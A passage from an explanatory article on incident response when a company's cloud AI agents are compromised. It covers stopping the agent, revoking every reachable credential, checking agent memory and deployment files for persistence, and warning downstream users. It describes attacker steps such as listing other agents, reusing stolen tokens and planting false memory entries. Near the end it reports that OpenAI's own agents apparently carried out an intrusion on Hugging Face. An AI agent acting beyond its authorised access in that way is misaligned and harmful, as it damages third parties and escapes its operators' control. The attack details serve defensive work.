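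The comparison with weeks is an estimate by Sygnia, which sells help with incidents like this one. Gaps in the victim's monitoring also probably let the attacker move quickly without being careful. The techniques were familiar, and the main change was that one person could run several in parallel.

A team that checks alerts every working day might catch a 72-hour attack before it ends, though an attack that starts on a Friday evening would be mostly over by Monday morning. Someone has to be on call to interrupt a one-hour attack. Elastic advertises that AI agents cut the time its own security team needs to assess an alert from 30 minutes to under three, but Mitigant's attack lasted less than three minutes.

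Only an automatic response is useful against the fastest attacks. The retailer could have a program remove the sales agent's permissions as soon as the agent tries to list the company's other agents. If that were a false alarm, staff would have to look up sales figures themselves for an hour. Applying the same rule to the ordering agent might stop deliveries, so the retailer may want a person to decide whether to cut off that agent. An automatic cut-off can't recover data that the thief has already copied.

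### Responding in order

Suppose the retailer discovers on Monday that its sales agent listed other agents and downloaded their images on Saturday night. The retailer should first stop the agent, then revoke every credential the attacker could have reached, look for lasting changes, and warn anyone outside the company who may be affected.

#### Stop the agent

Ending the agent's sessions stops malicious code in its runtime but doesn't stop a thief who has copied its token. The retailer should also remove the agent identity's permissions. Cloud services check those permissions on every request, so the copied token becomes useless before it expires.

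Investigators will need evidence from the runtime, but AgentCore destroys the agent's microVM when the session ends. The retailer should save what it can before ending the session, as long as this doesn't delay the shutdown for long.

An attacker may already hold more than one credential when the company detects the movement. Sygnia recommends allowing cloud management only from trusted addresses and letting servers connect only to approved destinations. These limits make stolen credentials harder to use while the company works out which ones the attacker has.

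Isolating infected machines before cancelling credentials also avoids a trap in the Miasma worm, which may delete the victim's files when someone cancels its decoy token.

#### Revoke every credential in reach

The retailer's list of possibly stolen credentials has to include the agent's own token, passwords in its settings, secrets its role could read, tokens for connected services such as Salesforce, and keys in any images or records the thief copied. If the logs don't show what the thief opened, it is safest to assume they opened everything the agent could reach.

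Revoking only part of a thief's access can fail even when the company replaces the right passwords. Suppose that on Saturday the thief found an administrator's key in one of the images and used it to create a new user account, as Sygnia's attacker did. On Monday the retailer deletes the sales agent's role, changes the database password and saves the new one in its store of secrets. The thief's account still works, so the thief signs in and reads the new password from the store within minutes.

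The retailer should have removed the thief's account first. In general, it makes sense to start with whatever can produce more credentials, such as administrator accounts, unfamiliar users and signing keys. CloudTrail records changes to users and permissions by default, so the retailer can search for every account and key that a compromised identity created, and then for anything those accounts created. It should also close the original way in before it issues new credentials, or the thief can steal those too.

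Responders can easily miss a credential. Cline deleted the wrong npm token, and Grafana Labs overlooked a workflow token that attackers then used to copy its private repositories. Hugging Face's first search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets it eventually recovered. Testing that each old credential no longer works catches errors like Cline's, but misses credentials that nobody listed.

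Hugging Face had begun replacing credentials before it knew who the intruders were. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation and asked the company to revoke them, which Hugging Face had already done.

#### Look for lasting changes

Replacing the sales agent doesn't remove any false entries from other agents' memory, so the retailer has to check the stores that the agent could write to. If the retailer had data events turned on, it can start with the stores that the agent actually wrote to. Otherwise, in the invented account with the wildcard role, it has to check all 12 stores.

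The attacker in Sygnia's case also modified deployment files. Rebuilding the retailer's servers from those files would reinstall the attacker's way in, so the retailer should compare the files with a reviewed earlier version before using them.

The retailer can compare the digest of each published copy of an image or package with a record the thief could not have changed. A match shows that nobody replaced the file after the build, but the build itself may have been compromised, so the retailer also needs to review the source code, the build cache and any changes to the release workflow during the intrusion. It should keep releases paused until both checks are done.

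#### Warn downstream users

If the thief could change the shopping app or the image behind the shop, other people may be running the thief's code. They need to know which versions to remove, when those versions were available, and which of their own credentials the code could have read. Uninstalling the package isn't enough if the thief has already taken their publishing token.

The retailer should send this warning before it finishes its investigation. It can tell everyone who might be affected to replace their credentials, and it can narrow the advice later. Google's first notice about the Drift theft covered only some Drift customers, and two days later Google had to extend the warning to all of them.

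Prompt public disclosure can also reach someone who has missing information about the attack, though they may not realise it right away. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. According to Willison, OpenAI did not realise until 20 July, during the exchange about the credentials, that its own agents had carried out the attack.
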